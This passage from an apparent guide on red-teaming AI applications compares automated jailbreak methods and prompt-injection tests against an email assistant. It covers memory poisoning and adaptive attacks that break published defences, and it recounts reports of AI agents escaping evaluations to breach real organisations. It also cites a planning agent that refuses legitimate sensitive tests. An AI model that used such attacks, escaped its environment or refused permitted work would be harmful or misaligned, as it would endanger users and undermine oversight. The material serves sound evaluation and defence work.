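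| Method | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral-8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model calls per request (Llama) | Calls to develop attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 60% | 53% | 81% | 4% | 26 | none listed |
| TAP (tree search) | 60% | 66% | 88% | 5% | 762 | none listed |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (learned strategies) | 67% | 76% | 96% | 2% | 8 | 60,000 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 96% | 28% | 14 | 82 |
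| "Pliny" (fixed expert-written prompt) | 63% | 37% | 91% | 14% | not listed | not listed |

AutoRedTeamer came first on Llama and Claude, tied on Mixtral and lost to AutoDAN-Turbo on GPT-4o. On Claude, no other automated method got above 5%, but a fixed prompt written by one human expert reached 14%. AutoRedTeamer had that prompt in its starting library, so part of its advantage came from the expert's earlier work.

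On Llama, the four original attacks alone reached 75%, the agent's additions alone 78%, and the full library 82%, so the additions contributed something the originals did not. A program that draws on published research will tend to test what researchers have already written about, although this one also combines ideas from several papers into new attacks. All four target models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. For a portfolio, the design matters more than the rates, because an attack that works on one application can be tried first on the next.

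### How testers measure coverage

Testers often lay out their results in a grid of risk types by attack types. For the email assistant, the rows might be leaked data, unauthorised messages and harmful advice, and the columns might be jailbreaks, injected emails and injected attachments. Each of the nine cells holds the number of attacks and the share that succeeded. An empty cell marks a combination that nobody has tested, and a row of high success rates shows a risk that the system handles badly under every type of attack in the grid.

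A full grid is weaker evidence than it appears. CAISI's success rates of 11% for old attacks and 81% for new ones would both belong in the cell for agent hijacking by injected text, so the cell's number depends on how good the attacks were. A grid also has no row for a risk that nobody listed, such as sycophancy in OpenAI's launch tests of its GPT-4o update. Because each cell holds one risk and one attack, a failure that needs two attacks in sequence may not appear in any cell.

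More specific risk categories help with risks that people have already named. Zhou and colleagues had AutoRedTeamer generate test cases from the names of 314 risk categories and compared them with AIR-Bench, which has human-curated prompts for the same categories. Attacks on Llama-3-Instruct-8B succeeded 21% of the time with AIR-Bench and 90% with AutoRedTeamer. The comparison favours AutoRedTeamer because it can revise failed cases while the benchmark's prompts stay fixed, but the result still shows that a fixed list can miss many failures in a category it officially covers.

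The researchers also measured the diversity of successful prompts. They converted prompts from three groups of risk categories into embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together) and plotted them. AutoRedTeamer's prompts covered a wider area than PAIR's and lay closer to the human-curated ones. Measuring diversity guards against counting fifty rewordings of one attack as fifty tests, but very different attacks could still all expose the same weakness.

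### Writing coverage into the search

Left to maximise its success rate, an automated attacker has every reason to repeat whatever works. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by making coverage a condition of the search. Their program, which they described in December 2025, looks for a set of prompts 𝒜 that maximises

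Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ × Vⱼ(pᵢ, M(pᵢ))

Here M(pᵢ) is the model's response to prompt pᵢ, Vⱼ scores from 0 to 1 how badly that response fails in risk category j, and wⱼ is the weight given to the category. The set has to meet three conditions. It can contain at most 1,000 prompts, the prompts must have a diversity score of at least 0.7, and failures must appear in at least a share γ of the k categories:

C(𝒜) = (1/k) × Σⱼ 𝟙[ max Vⱼ(p, M(p)) > τⱼ ] ≥ γ

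The maximum runs over all prompts in the set, and 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A category therefore counts as covered once one prompt raises its score above the threshold τⱼ. With six categories and γ set at 0.8, failures in five are enough.

The program starts with curated examples for each category. A language model expands them, and the program then mutates the prompts over several rounds, keeping those that expose a worse failure or add something new. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it found 47 failures that the researchers validated. With the same number of queries, AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attacker, found 23, standard templates 18, three human experts 12, and random prompts 5. Limiting the number of queries favors software over people, so the experts' result is poor evidence of what they could find in a few weeks.

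Removing the conditions one at a time gave the more useful result:

| Version of the search | Failures found | Categories with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 47 | 6 of 6 |
| No diversity condition | 39 | 4 of 6 |
| No coverage condition | 44 | 2 of 6 |
| Limit of 2,000 prompts | 49 | 6 of 6 |
| No limit on prompts | 52 | 6 of 6 |

Without the coverage condition, the search found 44 failures instead of 47, but none in four of the categories. A manager who saw only the totals would think the two runs were equally thorough. Returns also fell quickly as the budget grew. Doubling the limit from 1,000 prompts to 2,000 added two failures. With no limit, the search found 52 failures and, judging by the reported efficiency, used about 4,700 prompts. Under a fixed budget, the 3,700 prompts beyond the first 1,000 would probably be more useful for testing three or four other systems.

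C(𝒜) counts a category only when the search finds a failure there, so a model that is safe in two of the six categories can never score above 4/6, however many attacks are run. An organisation that used this definition across its whole portfolio would report lower coverage for its safer systems. It would do better to record the number of attacks tried and the number of failures found in each category.

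The experiment has one main target, a fairly small model of about 21 billion parameters. Some of the experiment's categories are also hard to interpret when the model isn't part of an application. In one case that Wei and colleagues describe under data exfiltration, the model produced realistic personal details that may have been invented. That is a concern, but a different one from an assistant sending out a real customer's record.

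### One operator and 674 attacks

In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) tested how much one person can do when an agent plans the assessment. They work at Dreadnode, a security company that sells the platform they used. An operator typed the objectives in ordinary language, and the agent then chose attacks, wrote and ran all the code, and sorted the results by severity.

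The agent tested Llama Scout, which Meta released in April 2025, against 68 goals involving harmful content and bias. It used three attack methods: tree search, a related graph-based search, and Crescendo. It combined these with five treatments of the wording: two kinds of persona framing, translation, an encoding, and no change. In about three hours, it completed 674 attacks with a total of 7,727 trials, or roughly 11 per attack. The reported attack success rate was 85%.

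That 85% matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks, but a finding isn't necessarily a successful jailbreak. The platform classified 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, 20 (3.0%) as partial and 253 (37.5%) as refusals. Full and partial jailbreaks add up to 421, so at least 152 findings must be attacks that the model refused. The study also reports exactly 152 low-severity findings. If those are the refused attacks, as seems likely, about 62% of the attacks at least partly succeeded.

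Dheekonda and colleagues also report success rates by method of 100% for Crescendo, 100% for graph search and 96% for tree search, which cannot average 85%. The platform may count success per goal, so that one successful attack among several is enough. Either way, a reader who sees 100% in a cell of the grid could easily think that every attack worked.

The speed could change how much a large organisation can test. If it had 200 systems with 12 versions each a year, a three-hour run on every version would take 2,400 × 3 = 7,200 hours. That is less than the 8,760 hours in a year, so a single installation could in principle keep up. But if each run produced 573 findings, people would have about 1.4 million to review. At one minute each, that would take nearly 23,000 hours, or the full-time work of about a dozen people. Better-defended systems would produce fewer findings, and many would be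 duplicates because systems share models. Even so, the bottleneck would shift from running attacks to deciding which results matter. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* makes the same point about the 232 findings that the platform marked as critical.

The study used only a small part of the framework. Dreadnode's catalogue then had more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways to transform a prompt, which gives at least 20,250 pairs for each goal. The case study used 15 of them. Many pairs make no sense, such as an image attack on a text-only system, but testing even a small fraction would take far longer than three hours. Dheekonda and colleagues write that their comprehensive assessments take days. By November, according to Agent Security Index, the catalogue had grown to over 70 methods and 600 transforms, or about 42,000 pairs. A team that ran the same 15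 tests in May and November would have covered about half as large a share of the catalogue the second time.

Llama Scout is also an older, mid-sized open model, and Help Net Security notes that a high success rate against it is weak evidence about current frontier systems. One model, Kimi K2, served as both attacker and judge. The researchers did not formally compare the agent's choices with those of experts, so the claim that it reduces weeks of work to hours rests on their own experience.

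The planning agent can itself create gaps in test coverage. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that it sometimes refuses to build legitimate tests on sensitive subjects, such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons, because its underlying model classifies the goal as harmful. An organisation that relies on such an agent could end up with no results for the risks it most needs to test, so it should check whether missing results are due to the agent's refusals.

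### What a run costs

Independent figures for the cost of an automated run are scarce. Wei and colleagues estimate their own cost at about $12.50 per failure found, including model calls and computing, or roughly $590 for all 47. Dheekonda and colleagues describe their costs only as computing and data storage. Of the six commercial platforms that Agent Security Index compared, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices, with paid plans at $149 and $1,499 a month. Promptfoo's free edition allows 10,000 probes a month, or 50 for each of 200 systems.

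The number of model calls is a better basis for comparing methods, though the price of a call varies. Based on the AutoRedTeamer study's averages for Llama, 240 requests would take about 6,200 calls with PAIR, 183,000 with TAP, 62,000 with AutoDAN-Turbo and 3,400 with AutoRedTeamer. TAP and PAIR had the same 60% success rate on Llama, but TAP made 29 times as many calls.

A portfolio can reverse this ranking. AutoDAN-Turbo spends most of its calls once, while it develops its strategies, and then needs 8 per request against AutoRedTeamer's 14. If those strategies carried over unchanged to other systems, AutoDAN-Turbo would become the cheaper method after

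(60,000 − 82) / (14 − 8) ≈ 10,000 requests

which is about 42 systems at 240 requests each. Whether they would carry over is uncertain, and a cheaper search that finds fewer failures may be no bargain. But a method that looks extravagant in a test of one model can make sense for an organisation with hundreds.

### What a chat window leaves out

The Dreadnode agent sent text to a model and read its text replies. Wei and colleagues did essentially the same. Neither experiment included an employee's mailbox, a company's permissions or a tool that could send a real message.

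To test whether an outsider could attack the email assistant, the program has to put hostile text in an email and wait for the search component to retrieve it. The attack fails if the assistant never retrieves the email or if a defence catches it, as in the LLMail-Inject contest. A chat test includes neither obstacle, so it can overstate a risk as well as miss one.

A chat test without the real permissions might show the assistant agreeing to forward a file that it could never open in practice. Short tests also miss attacks that take effect later through the assistant's memory. If an assistant saves notes between sessions, a hostile email on Monday could cause it to save a false note that affects a payment on Thursday, and a test that ends with Monday's reply would record a pass.

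An agent that takes several steps can also do harm in an early step and still finish with a harmless answer. The assistant might search the mailbox for passwords, send them to a stranger and then produce an accurate summary of the morning's mail. A judge that reads only the summary would find nothing wrong. Testers need a record of each tool call. To catch a backdoored tool such as postmark-mcp, they also need a record of the outgoing mail.

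Automated red teaming tools have begun to cover agents as well as models. Microsoft (2025) extended its PyRIT-based AI Red Teaming Agent from models to agent pipelines in a public preview. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026) assessed the toolkit against threats specific to agents, including attacks on memory. Agent Security Index advises buyers to check whether a tool can attack the real application, hide instructions in documents and web pages, hold a long conversation, and run on every release. Even if a tool can connect to an application, someone must still set up the mailbox, files and accounts behind it. For 200 systems with different connectors, that set-up may take more work than the attacks.

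### Realistic tests in a closed environment

Testers should run these attacks on a copy of the assistant and never on the company's real mailbox, where a successful attack could send a customer a forged invoice or leak a confidential file. The copy needs the same model, system prompt, filters and permissions, and a mailbox of invented messages. Testers can plant a fictitious secret in one message and then look for it in everything the assistant sends. The test mail server records outgoing messages without delivering them. After each run, the testers reset the mailbox and the assistant's memory so that one attack doesn't affect the next.

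Every simplification makes the test a little less informative, because an assistant may behave differently if its simulated tools return tidy answers, never time out, or hold only twenty emails. But each real connection that testers add for realism gives the assistant, or the agent attacking it, a possible way to affect systems outside the test.

In 2026, AI agents got out of their test environments and reached real organisations. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Earlier that month, agents that were supposed to be isolated during an OpenAI cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to AFP's *Nearly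 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026).

The agents in these incidents were taking tests of hacking ability, and an ordinary email assistant has neither their skills nor their instructions. An agent that plans red-team attacks is more like them, since it has a catalogue of attacks and can write and run code. Its operators have to confine it as carefully as the system it is testing, with credentials that work only inside the environment and a network that blocks connections to anything outside it. Someone can change those network settings as easily as a system prompt, so testers need to recheck them before each run.

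## Can an automated score tell a real regression from noise?

Suppose automated attacks on the email assistant succeeded in 1% of trials before an update and in 3% after it. The update may have made the assistant easier to attack, but the rate could also have risen by chance, because the provider changed the model that week, or because the judge model became stricter. Ignoring the rise may leave a real weakness in place, but investigating every such rise will take up experts' time on systems that haven't changed.

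### Different answers from an unchanged system

A language model usually picks each token of its reply at random, favouring more likely ones. The temperature setting controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much this randomness affects refusals. Four small open models each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all get the same label.

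At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, which should remove the randomness. Even then, 5% to 12% of the requests received more than one label. Servers process many users' requests together, and the mix affects how the hardware rounds its calculations. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and that changes the rest of the reply. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12% to 58% of responses were identical between runs at temperature zero. Only 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts changed, though, and changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. An average over many prompts is therefore much steadier than the verdict on any one of them, and a single attack that worked yesterday but fails today is weak evidence of a fix.

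Larsen tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on plain requests without jailbreaks, so larger models under attack may vary more or less. Instability also depended on the subject, with about 89% of copyright requests unstable but none of the 15 about self-harm.

Unannounced provider changes also add variation, and some providers make them more often than others. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. When they asked four other providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. A tester who notices a shift may therefore be unable to confirm its cause.

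### One attempt or many

An attacker who can try again benefits from this variation. When CAISI repeated each attack in its five-task hijacking test 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts.

If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed more than 99.99% of the time. The lower observed figure suggests that the attack worked readily in some cases and almost never in others. A test with one attempt per case can't distinguish this mix from one where the attack works about half the time in every case.

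Two success rates are hard to compare unless they were measured with the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another on Llama 2 13B. The first method picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the second had only one response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time.

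Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak to see how much repetition alone could achieve. An earlier study had reported 31% success on these requests with one response per request. With 50 responses per request at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The two studies used different judges, so repetition may not explain the whole rise.

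Some of the "harmful" requests were also harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers found that only one of ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied. If an organisation changes its number of attempts, its temperature or its list of requests between two releases, it also changes what its score measures.

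### Errors by the judge

Chouldechova and colleagues also work out how judge errors distort a success rate. Let α be the true rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per prompt, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. The figures imply that it correctly flags 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

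When successful attacks are rare, even a few false positives distort the score. If a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 2% of failed ones, a true success rate of 1% appears as 2.9%, and a true rate of 3% appears as 4.6%. The score therefore rises by only about 60% when the true rate triples.

An update that changes only an assistant's tone can alter these error rates. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful, and then had a language model rewrite the responses as stories. People who labelled the stories gave the same verdicts as before, but the judges did not:

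| Judge | Harmful responses missed: original | As a story | Harmless responses flagged: original | As a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

With only 50 responses of each kind, a single response shifts the rate by two percentage points, so the small differences mean little. The rise for the HarmBench classifier amounts to 12 more missed harms. A company that gave its assistant a more literary style could see the attack success rate measured by this judge fall and wrongly conclude that the assistant had become safer.

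Attacks can distort responses further. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five attack methods on four open models. One judge picked out responses that looked harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of these. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, though the paper appears to have attached its percentages to the wrong groups. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges often did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on one model's responses to plain requests and 58% on another's.

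These results look much worse than those of Eiras and colleagues partly because one judge had already labeled every response in the sample harmful. The sample therefore left out the obvious refusals that make up most of a normal run, and it can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed. But the flagged responses are the ones that determine a success rate. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to err. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

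Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed and were still wrong. Switching judges can also change the score. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports that two newer judges gave success rates about 30% apart on each of two models.

A judge's own update can have the same effect. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific comments on each. Grading proposals differs from judging attacks, so the sizes of these shifts may not carry over. But the results contradict the common assumption that a newer judge is simply stricter.

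### How many trials a comparison needs

Even with a perfect judge, small differences take many trials to detect. The calculations below assume the judge makes no mistakes and the trials are independent, meaning the result of one gives no information about another.

Suppose none of 300 attacks succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

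p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

so a clean result in 300 trials still allows a true rate of about 1% at 95% confidence. An attacker with 40 attempts at 1% each would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

To compare two releases with success rates p₁ and p₂, testers have to choose how often they will accept a false alarm on an unchanged system (the significance level) and how often they want to detect a real change of that size (the power). At 5% significance and 80% power, the standard approximation for the number of trials per release is

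n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 1% and 3%, this gives 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 760. The imperfect judge described above turns these rates into 2.9% and 4.6%, which raises the number to about 1,830.

An organisation with 200 systems and 12 versions of each a year would need about 1.8 million trials a year (2,400 versions × 760 trials) to watch a single risk at this precision. That may be practical for short chat tests, but much less so when each trial requires resetting a mailbox and waiting for an agent to finish a task.

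Testing many systems at once also produces false alarms. If none of the 200 systems has changed, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will report about 10 changes in each round. A release gate, a check that can block an update, would hold up those releases for no reason. If ten systems really have got worse by the amount the test was designed to detect, the test would find about eight of them, while the other 190 would produce nine or ten false alarms, so more than half the alarms would be false.

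Testers can reduce the number of false alarms by demanding stronger evidence. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, can adjust its results for the number of comparisons. The simplest adjustment divides the 5% threshold by 200, which would raise the requirement from 760 trials per release to nearly 2,000. Testers could use fewer trials by repeating the comparison, with fresh trials, for only the 18 or so systems that raised an alarm. On average this would leave about half a false alarm, but it would also miss one or two of the eight real regressions.

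Checking a running score too often can also cause false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated the common practice of testing for a shift at 5% significance every time a new result arrives. This procedure raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li recommends sequential tests, which limit the overall false-alarm rate however often a team checks.

### Attacks that resemble one another

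Attack prompts are rarely independent. An automated attacker may produce ten rewordings of one idea, and a system that resists the first will probably resist most of the others. If the 300 failed attacks consisted of 30 ideas with ten rewordings each, and the rewordings of each idea always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the success rate would be about 9.5%, not 1%.

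Real prompts usually fall between these extremes. If each idea has m rewordings and the correlation between their results is ρ, then n trials provide about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ten rewordings and a correlation of 0.5, 760 trials are worth about 138.

Ordinary error bars ignore this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of the email assistant's tests, the comparison that seemed to need 760 trials would need about 2,100 to 4,800. The study addresses the problem by resampling, repeatedly drawing random sets of whole questions, with all their paraphrases, and recalculating the result to see how much it varies.

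The systems in a portfolio aren't independent either. If 150 of them share a model and a judge, false alarms still average about ten per round, but they tend to occur together. There might be only two in a quiet round and a hundred after the judge changes. A simultaneous rise in alarms across unrelated applications is a good reason to check what they share before investigating each one.

Statistical corrections can't make a list of known attacks representative of what attackers will try next. Old attacks succeeded 11% of the time in CAISI's testing, and even very narrow error bars on that figure would not have indicated that new attacks would succeed 81% of the time.

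### What better evidence costs

Repeated runs reduce the noise on each prompt. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, one run agreed with the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, but only 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Three runs at the higher temperature raised this to 94.8%. Testers should use the deployed system's temperature, since a steadier score at another setting is a measurement of a different configuration. Repetition can't make up for a shortage of different attacks. With 1,000 trials, running 500 distinct attacks twice each will usually give a better estimate of the overall rate than running 50 attacks 20 times each.

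A paired comparison can detect smaller changes with the same prompts, because it runs each prompt on both versions and counts only those whose result changed. Suppose 10 of 500 attacks succeed on the old version and 20 on the new one. If these are treated as separate samples, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time even if nothing had changed, so it is not quite significant. But suppose nine of the original ten attacks still succeed, one now fails and 11 others now succeed. Random variation should produce changes in both directions about equally often, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur only about 0.6% of the time. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided form of this method, which is called McNemar's test, to detect small losses of accuracy.

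Pairing requires the old version to still be available, and rerunning it alongside the new one doubles the cost. Testers can also run the old version against itself, as the *Calibrated Instrument* study does, to see how large a difference appears when nothing has changed.

For some harms, testers can do without a judge model by checking the assistant's actions, such as whether it sent a planted secret to a test mail server. Someone has to build and maintain these checks, and they can be faulty. CAISI's staff, for example, spent several days improving AgentDojo, which included fixing bugs in its standard hijacking scenarios. Checking actions also can't show whether the assistant has given harmful medical advice.

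For harms like these, people need to review some of the judge's verdicts. If the judge flags 30 responses in 760 trials, one person could read them all in an hour or two and remove the false positives. Finding missed harms takes longer. If the reviewer also reads 100 of the 730 unflagged responses and finds nothing harmful, about 3% of the unflagged responses could still be harmful. That would be some 22 responses, almost as many as the judge flagged. Auditors should sample separately from each system and type of attack, since the judge's error rates may differ between them.

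A team can also freeze the judge by keeping its model version, instructions and settings fixed. This rules out a judge update as the explanation for a change in scores, but *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that a frozen judge still varies between runs. *PromptOps* (2026) describes an unchanged judge gradually losing agreement with people because users, policies or the cases themselves have changed. Eventually the team will need a new judge. Zhang and Yang suggest first giving it about 200 scoring tasks on known examples, to see whether it is stricter or more lenient, ranks cases differently or no longer distinguishes between them. If the team has kept the old responses, the new judge can also rescore them, so that both releases have scores from the same judge.

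Li's method checks the current judge at regular intervals by having it rescore a fixed set of examples that people labeled in advance. An update to the email assistant can't affect these examples, so a shift in their scores points to a change in the judge. In tests on ratings of response quality, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge in all 60 runs. It correctly attributed score shifts to a stricter scoring prompt in 110 of 120 runs. The complete monitor, which used a cheaper judge for most items, cost about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score everything. If the judge and the system change at about the same time, however, the method attributes the shift to the judge, and someone has to test the system again.

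Checking for provider changes costs far less. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring of one endpoint costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, or $28 for 200 endpoints. For providers that don't return log probabilities, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only the model's outputs and costs a thirtieth as much as the next-best output-only method. An alert gives testers the date of a likely change to compare with their scores, but it can't show whether the system has become less safe.

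### A severe failure inside a better average

A precise average can still point in the wrong direction if it mixes harms of different severity. Suppose testers run 1,000 attacks on the email assistant before and after an update:

| Attacker's goal | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|
| Send a harmless message to a stranger (900 trials) | 90 (10%) | 45 (5%) |
| Send a confidential file to a stranger (100 trials) | 0 (0%) | 5 (5%) |
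| All attacks (1,000 trials) | 90 (9%) | 50 (5%) |

The overall success rate has fallen by almost half, but the assistant now leaks confidential files. One of CAISI's five tasks, stealing files for ransom, had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against dismissing such a risk for that reason.

Reporting each harm separately makes the new leaks visible. Li found that when one kind of quality fell mildly in a single topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fall, even when the stronger judge scored 30% of the items. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same amount of scoring. But dividing the results leaves fewer trials in each group. In the table, the rise from zero leaks to five in 100 trials is just short of significance at the 5% level on an exact two-sided test.

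Testers don't need a statistically significant change in the leak rate to act on those five leaks, because one confirmed leak proves that the assistant can send a confidential file to a stranger. For the most severe harms, a sensible rule is to investigate every confirmed success, even if the average has improved.

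## What do expert testers find that automated tests miss?

An automated test of the email assistant can count leaked files because someone has already identified leaks as a harm. Expert testers do much of their work before the harms are identified, finding out what the application is for, who could misuse it, and which of its parts could fail together. They may also notice a harm that nobody had listed. AI agents can now do some of this work, and the results of experiments comparing people with software appear to conflict on which is better.

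### An engagement from scoping to report

Microsoft's red team first chooses possible harms, then traces how someone could cause each one. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend this because it is more likely to produce findings that matter in practice than starting from a favourite attack. For the email assistant, testers might start with the company paying a supplier's invoice into a criminal's account. An outsider could cause this with a hostile email, or the assistant could cause it without any attacker by confusing two suppliers with similar names. The two routes need different tests, and a tool that only generates attacks would cover only the first.

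Testers and the system's owners then have to agree on what counts as a failure. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, advise settling this before testing begins. They work at Scale AI, which sells such tests. Most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, so a model that refuses everything suspicious would fail many legitimate users. Scale therefore scores the request and the reply separately, and counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. An email assistant also fails if it won't forward an invoice to the company's own accountant.

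During the attack phase, the expert tries something, studies the response and decides what to try next. Microsoft's red team records the system it attacked, the person it imitated, the techniques it used, the weakness that let them work, the impact, and the steps needed to reproduce the attack. The red team only identifies risks, and the product team has to fix them. Microsoft tested and repaired the Phi-3 language models over several rounds.

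Testers' findings can lead a developer to redesign a safeguard instead of only patching it. Government testers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI attacked successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that protect its models against misuse. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the findings led Anthropic to change the filters' architecture.

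### Where judgment comes in

Several minor weaknesses can add up to a serious one. In the Microsoft operation that ended with the theft of private user data, testers wrote prompts by hand that first got the application to reveal its internal functions, then got it to write a script that used them, and finally got the script to run. A program that scored each step separately could have rated the first two as trivial, because a list of function names reveals little and a script has no effect until it runs.

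CAISI's testers did something similar with ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on a user's behalf. Burges Salmon reports that the testers combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking and, under certain conditions, could control a user's session remotely and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. A conventional security scanner would probably not have tested for agent hijacking, and a tool that only generates prompts would not have checked for the software flaws.

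Someone also has to recognise new harms. To see whether a persuasive language model could run a phone scam, Microsoft's team connected one to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The system could hold a spoken conversation intended to draw a victim into the scam. No existing benchmark covered this. The demonstration did not measure how many people would fall for the scam. Once a team has described a harm like this, others can write automated tests for it.

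Specialist content is also difficult to assess, because a non-specialist may be unable to tell whether, for example, advice about a drug interaction is dangerous. Microsoft's testers have brought in subject experts when neither they nor a judge model could assess a reply, and Scale has security experts decide whether code that an agent has built is dangerous. Microsoft is also working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that separate acceptable replies to people in distress from risky ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, yet most research assumes an attacker.

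Translating a test set does not adapt it to another country, because what people regard as harmful depends partly on local politics and culture, and a translation keeps the assumptions of whoever wrote the original. Refusals themselves can carry over between languages. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well from safety training conducted only in English.

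These cases come from the organisations that did the testing, and nobody ran an automated tool on the same products to see whether it would have found the same failures.

### Twelve defences and 29 shared scenarios

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *The Attacker Moves Second*, as part of a larger study in which they attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some defences added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some filtered text with a separate detector, and some hid a signal that an attack would disturb. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

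Against two defences that rely on prompt wording, AgentDojo's static attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while a largely automated adaptive search succeeded in over 95% of scenarios.

Knowing how a defence works can also make attacks much more successful. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time once the researchers supplied a full description. An expert who reads the design documents can therefore contribute a lot even if software writes every attack.

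The researchers also ran an online contest with over 500 participants. It shared 29 scenarios with the search, each a combination of an agent task, a model and a defence or no defence:

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| Static attack | 0% |
| Automated search, one run of up to 800 queries | 69% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Two other individuals who tried all 29 | Below 69% |
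| All participants together | 100% |

The 100% means that in each scenario, at least one participant succeeded. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had a single run, and Nasr and colleagues note that its results vary widely between runs. If every run had an independent 69% chance in every scenario, three runs would break 1 − 0.31³, or 97%, of the scenarios. The true gain would probably be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, but the number of tries could still explain much of the gap. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so restarting it might help more than letting it run on.

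The best individual beat the automated search by about two scenarios, which is weak evidence that humans are better, particularly since participants put more effort into some scenarios than others. But nobody told participants which defence they faced, or whether there was one, while the search had access to the detectors' verdicts and confidence scores.

People also had to check the software's output. In one experiment, an attacker model trained by trial and error raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. The team verified the successful attacks by hand. The researchers looked quickly through the search's results and saw no entirely new strategy.

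### The case for automation

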